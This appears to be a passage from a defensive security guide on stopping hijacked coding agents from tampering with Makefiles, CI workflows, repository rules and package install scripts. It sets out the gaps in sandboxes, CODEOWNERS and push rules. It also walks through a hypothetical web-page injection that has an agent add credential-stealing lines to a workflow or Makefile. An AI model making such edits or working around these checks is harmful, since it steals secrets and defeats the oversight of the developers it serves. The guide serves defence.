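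VS Code's check has also had gaps, and GitHub published two advisories about them in November 2025. The advisories probably correspond to two security bypasses in Microsoft's records. Microsoft (2025) fixed one of these in version 0.32.5 of the Copilot Chat extension on 11 November, and the other is the subject of Microsoft's *CVE-2025-62453 GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*. Another bypass, with a severity of 8.4 out of 10, became public in June 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-45482* (2026) attributes it to a failure to keep a path inside its intended folder, but doesn't identify the check that an attacker could avoid.

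Operating-system limits are harder to bypass, but they can fail too. Zed warns that bugs in the operating system or in its own code could let an agent write to a file meant to be read-only. The limits also cover only programs inside the sandbox. OpenAI notes that MCP servers and app connectors have separate controls, so an MCP server that can write files may still be able to change a folder that is read-only in Codex. On Linux, Zed sets its restrictions once, when it creates the sandbox, so a folder that wasn't a Git repository then can become one later, with metadata that the agent controls.

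The hardest gap to close is in files the agent is supposed to edit. OpenAI and Zed both warn that a line the agent adds to a build file, such as a Makefile, can later run outside the sandbox. Zed gives a Rust example in which the editor's own code analysis runs part of the project without the user starting anything.

A team could make the Makefile read-only, but then its agents couldn't maintain the build. If the team leaves the file writable, it can run builds in a sandbox too, so that any line an agent adds has the same limits wherever it runs. It can also use the repository's code-owner and branch rules to require a named person's approval before the change is merged. A developer may still build the branch on her own machine before that approval, so she needs to read the change first or run the build in a sandbox.

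## Checks made by the repository and the package manager

GitHub applies a repository's rules on its own servers, so they hold even if an attacker controls the agent and the developer's laptop. But the rules can't stop a command that runs before anything reaches GitHub, and anyone with an administrator's credentials can turn them off, so a team should keep those credentials off machines where agents work. Package managers also have useful checks, but those run on the laptop and follow a list in the project folder.

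### A separate permission for workflow files

According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, a token with the `repo` scope can read and write code, but it needs a second scope, `workflow`, to add or change CI workflow files. GitHub (2020) added a similar permission for GitHub Apps, another way to connect outside programs to GitHub.

An agent with its own token rarely needs permission to edit workflow files, since few of its pull requests touch CI. If the team leaves this permission out of the token, GitHub rejects a push that contains a workflow edit, so the edited workflow never runs.

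The permission covers only the `.github/workflows` folder. *GitHub OAuth scope issue preventing writes to workflow files in Zapier integration*, a forum post by a user of the automation service Zapier, describes a connection that lacked the permission. It could write to the project's main folder and elsewhere in `.github`, but not to `.github/workflows`. A hijacked agent without the permission could therefore still change a script that a workflow runs.

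GitHub also makes an exception if an identical file with the same path already exists on another branch. This presumably keeps ordinary merges between branches from failing, but it could let an agent restore an outdated workflow that the team has fixed on `main`. Scopes apply only to tokens, so they don't help if the agent pushes with the developer's SSH key.

### Requiring a named reviewer

A team can name the people who must approve changes to particular files. It lists them in a file called `CODEOWNERS`:

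```
/.github/       @acme/build
/Makefile       @acme/build
/package.json   @acme/build
```

GitHub then asks the build team to review any pull request that changes these files. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that an administrator has to turn on a separate setting to require the team's approval.

GitHub takes the list from the branch that the pull request would change, so a pull request can't drop its own reviewers. A merged change to `CODEOWNERS`, though, applies to every later pull request. GitHub uses the last pattern that matches, so one broad line at the bottom could take the build team off every file. The first line in the example guards against this if `CODEOWNERS` is in the `.github` folder.

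Mistakes in the CODEOWNERS file can also weaken it. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax, and it assigns nobody if the person named lacks write access to the repository. When a line names several owners, approval from one of them is enough.

GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes an alternative that keeps the list in the repository's settings, where a pull request can't change it. An administrator can name up to 15 teams and choose the files and the number of approvals for each team.

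A hijacked agent could push one more commit after a reviewer has approved its work. GitHub can cancel an approval when the changes no longer match what the reviewer saw, and it calls this the safer choice for teams worried about commits added after approval. It can also require approval from someone other than the last person to push.

Any account that can write to the repository can mark an automated check as passed, unless the team specifies which app must report the result. An organization can require a workflow stored in another repository, so that a pull request can't edit its own check. But that workflow may still run `npm test`, and the pull request can change what that command does.

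If a repository requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count a developer's approval of a pull request she asked Copilot to make, so someone else has to review it. That reviewer doesn't have to be a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot approve changes, though the option is off by default. In most of their tests, Isbarov and colleagues got reviewing agents to overlook flaws, which is a good reason to keep the option off for control files.

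### Refusing the push

Code owners protect `main`, but GitHub may run an edited workflow from the branch where it was edited before any owner has looked at it. A push rule acts earlier by rejecting any push that changes a listed path, on every branch and in every fork, according to GitHub's *About rulesets*. GitHub's *Push Rules are now generally available, and updates to custom properties* (2024) gave workflow files as an example of files to protect.

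Push rules work only in private and internal repositories on paid plans, so a public project has to rely on token permissions and code owners.

A team can exempt certain people, teams or apps from a rule. The blog post *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets* (ghsioux, 2025) offers a ready-made rule that lets only administrators change workflows. The rule also exempts an administrator's agent if it pushes with the administrator's account, so it is safer to exempt a few people who don't give their agents their credentials.

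GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026) describes a new way to exempt chosen paths from push rules. In its example, a team blocks JAR files, which contain compiled Java code, everywhere except in the folder for Gradle's wrapper. The exempted JAR file runs during builds, so a team that copies this example should give it a code owner. Exempting a workflow file because it seems harmless would be a mistake, since any workflow file can request any of the repository's secrets.

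### Holding back runs and secrets

GitHub normally waits for a person's approval before it runs CI on Copilot's pull requests, which delays test results. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) gives this delay as the reason for letting administrators turn the requirement off. GitHub warns that doing so may let unreviewed code write to the repository or access its secrets.

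For other agents, administrators can use GitHub's newer policies to set which users, roles and apps may start workflows, and which events, such as `push`, may trigger them. A trial mode shows what a rule would block before it takes effect.

A team can also limit what a run receives. These lines in a workflow file let the job token read the code but not push changes:

```
permissions:
  contents: read
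```

Adding `persist-credentials: false` to the step that downloads the code keeps the token out of the downloaded folder. This is the one-line fix that Isbarov and colleagues tested. Both settings limit what a harmful Makefile can do, but an agent that can edit the workflow can remove them.

Microsoft recommends using a separate key for each workflow and environment, giving each key as few permissions as possible, and setting up alerts for when somebody uses a key from an unfamiliar address. When an agent runs inside a workflow, Microsoft advises never combining three things: text from strangers, access to secrets, and the ability to change or send anything.

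The most valuable secrets belong in a protected environment. A GitHub environment, such as `production`, has its own secrets, and a job receives them only if the workflow names the environment and the job meets the environment's conditions. In the repository's settings, the team can limit the environment to jobs from `main`, require a person to approve each job, or both. If an agent deletes the environment's name from the workflow, the job loses the secrets.

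A person can approve a job without reviewing its code. Someone who releases a publishing key every Friday, for example, may check only the version number.

npm plans to add a person's approval to publishing itself. From about January 2027, tokens that bypass two-factor authentication will no longer publish a package directly, according to GitHub. They will only be able to stage a release, which a person must then approve. This should make such tokens less useful to thieves like those who attacked Cline and Nx. Projects can also use trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts releases from a particular workflow without a stored token, but then an edit to that workflow could still publish something harmful.

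### What package managers run by default

Most JavaScript package managers no longer run install scripts from the packages they download. The entries for Yarn, Bun and Deno are based on *Make install scripts opt-in*.

| Package manager | What it does with dependencies' install scripts | Where a team allows them |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Skips them and lists the packages afterwards | `allowScripts` in `package.json` |
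| npm 11 | Runs them and lists those nobody has reviewed | The same field |
| pnpm 12 | Skips them, and the install fails until somebody allows or denies them | `allowBuilds` in `pnpm-workspace.yaml` |
| Yarn Berry | Skips them | `dependenciesMeta` in `package.json` |
| Bun | Skips them, except for about 400 packages it trusts by default | `trustedDependencies` in `package.json` |
| Deno | Skips them | The `--allow-scripts` option |

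npm describes its approval list in version 11 as advisory, so a developer who hasn't upgraded may still have the older behaviour without realising it.

According to Robert, Java's Maven and Go don't run packages' code during installation, and PHP's Composer runs only the project's own scripts. Ruby packages can run code when they compile native extensions. Python packages can run code if they come as source archives, although most now come prebuilt.

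Blocking install scripts mainly breaks packages that compile or download a native program. With npm 12, the installation appears to succeed, but the program is missing and the application fails later. pnpm shows the problem immediately, though this can be a nuisance. Classmethod's *4 Pitfalls I Hit When Upgrading from pnpm v10 to v11* describes the same failure in CI when nobody has committed the file with the approvals. *Make install scripts opt-in* argues that only a small and shrinking minority of packages need these scripts, because many now include prebuilt programs.

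These defaults protect well against a malicious package but less well against a hijacked agent, which can edit the project's own scripts and the approval list. An agent trying to fix a missing program also has a good reason to run `npm install-scripts approve --all`, which approves every package awaiting review, according to npm. A pull request should show the new entries in the approval list, but by then the scripts may have run on the developer's laptop.

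pnpm doesn't let a project's files decide everything. pnpm's *Build Settings* explains that the project can't choose the server for shared build results, because a malicious repository could then have the user's token sent to its own server. pnpm also requires approval before it links agent skills from a downloaded package. But the list of allowed build scripts is still in the project, and a project file called `.pnpmfile.mjs` runs even when the user has turned scripts off.

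Platform One, a US military software platform, describes a stricter approach in *NPM CI Lifecycle Script Security Controls*. Its CI installs packages with all scripts disabled, including the project's own. The platform sets this option in the install command, so an edit to `package.json` shouldn't be able to remove it.

Some package managers also wait before installing new releases. Starting with version 11, pnpm doesn't install releases less than 24 hours old, which gives researchers time to find malicious ones. npm has a similar setting, but it is off by default. Robert points out that such delays also hold back urgent security fixes.

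### A policy for a team of five

In a hypothetical team of five developers with a private repository, two form the build team. The team's coding agents push through a GitHub App that has no permission to change workflows. A rule also prevents the app from starting CI, so a developer starts each run after looking at the changed files.

| Files | Can the agent's token change them? | Who must approve |
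|---|---|---|
| `.github`, `.vscode`, `.devcontainer` and shared agent settings | No, because a push rule exempts only the build team | The other member of the build team |
| `Makefile`, `package.json`, the lock file and scripts that CI runs | Yes | A member of the build team |
| Everything else | Yes | Any developer except the last to push |

The team divides its secrets by how much damage a thief could do with them.

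| Secret | Where the team keeps it | How a job gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Token for uploading test reports | The repository | The workflow names it, on any branch |
| Key for the test server | An environment that accepts only `main` | Automatically, after a merge |
| Publishing and production keys | Another environment that accepts only `main` | A build-team member who didn't start the run approves it |

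GitHub has traditionally offered required approval for environments in private repositories only on its Enterprise plan. A team on a cheaper plan may have to do without that step but could still use the restriction to `main` and npm's staged releases.

Suppose a web page hijacks one developer's agent. In one case, the agent adds a line to a workflow to send the publishing key to an attacker. In the other, it adds a line to the Makefile's `test` recipe to search for credentials.

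| Moment | Workflow edit | Makefile edit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs `make test` on her laptop | The line doesn't run | The line runs with her access |
| The agent pushes a branch | GitHub refuses the push | GitHub accepts the push |
| A developer starts CI on the branch | | The line runs with a read-only token and any secrets the test step uses |
| Somebody tries to merge | | The build team must approve |
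| The team publishes a release | | If the reviewer missed the line and the job runs `make test`, the line may be able to read the publishing key |

If the agent pushes with the developer's SSH key, the push rule still blocks the workflow edit unless the developer is on the build team. If she is, the push succeeds and the edited workflow can run immediately. It can read the test-report token but not the publishing key, because the environment doesn't accept jobs from other branches. To reach the publishing key, the attacker would need the other build-team member to approve the merge and someone to approve the release.

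The Makefile edit may do its worst damage before it reaches GitHub, and none of the policy's checks protects the credentials on the developer's laptop. The team can reduce the loss by building agents' changes in a sandbox without access to her credentials and by keeping production keys off laptops. If the line has already run, rejecting the pull request protects her colleagues, but she still has to replace every credential the line could have read.

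### What the policy costs

If the team's agents open 40 pull requests a week and change CI files as often as those in Ghaleb's study, about three pull requests a week will fall under the workflow rules. More will change `package.json`, because adding a library changes that file. The build team has only two people, so when one is on holiday, many merges could be delayed and nobody could approve the other's changes. The team could let a third developer approve changes to `package.json` and keep the stricter rule for workflows.

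A named reviewer may still miss one harmful line in a long pull request. GitHub shows her that the Makefile has changed, but not which line matters. Requiring agents to put changes to control files in a separate, small pull request would help. This wouldn't prevent approval fatigue, however, and it would add to the number of approvals. Khan worried that developers would automate their approvals of Copilot's CI runs, and they could automate these approvals too.

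Agents also have legitimate CI work, such as updating an old action or repairing a failing job. Under this policy, an agent could put the proposed workflow in the pull request's description for a build-team member to read and commit. For a large update, where that would be tedious, the team could instead check that no valuable secrets remain at the repository level, then give the agent a temporary token with the `workflow` scope and exempt its app from the push rule for that task.

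Robert, an engineer, writes that he has almost never seen npm's older option for ignoring scripts turned on in production, but that is one person's impression. In Soualhi and Suleiman's study, about half of the agents' merged changes had no comment or review from a second person, so GitHub wasn't requiring a review for those merges unless somebody bypassed a rule. This gives a rough indication of how many teams require reviews.
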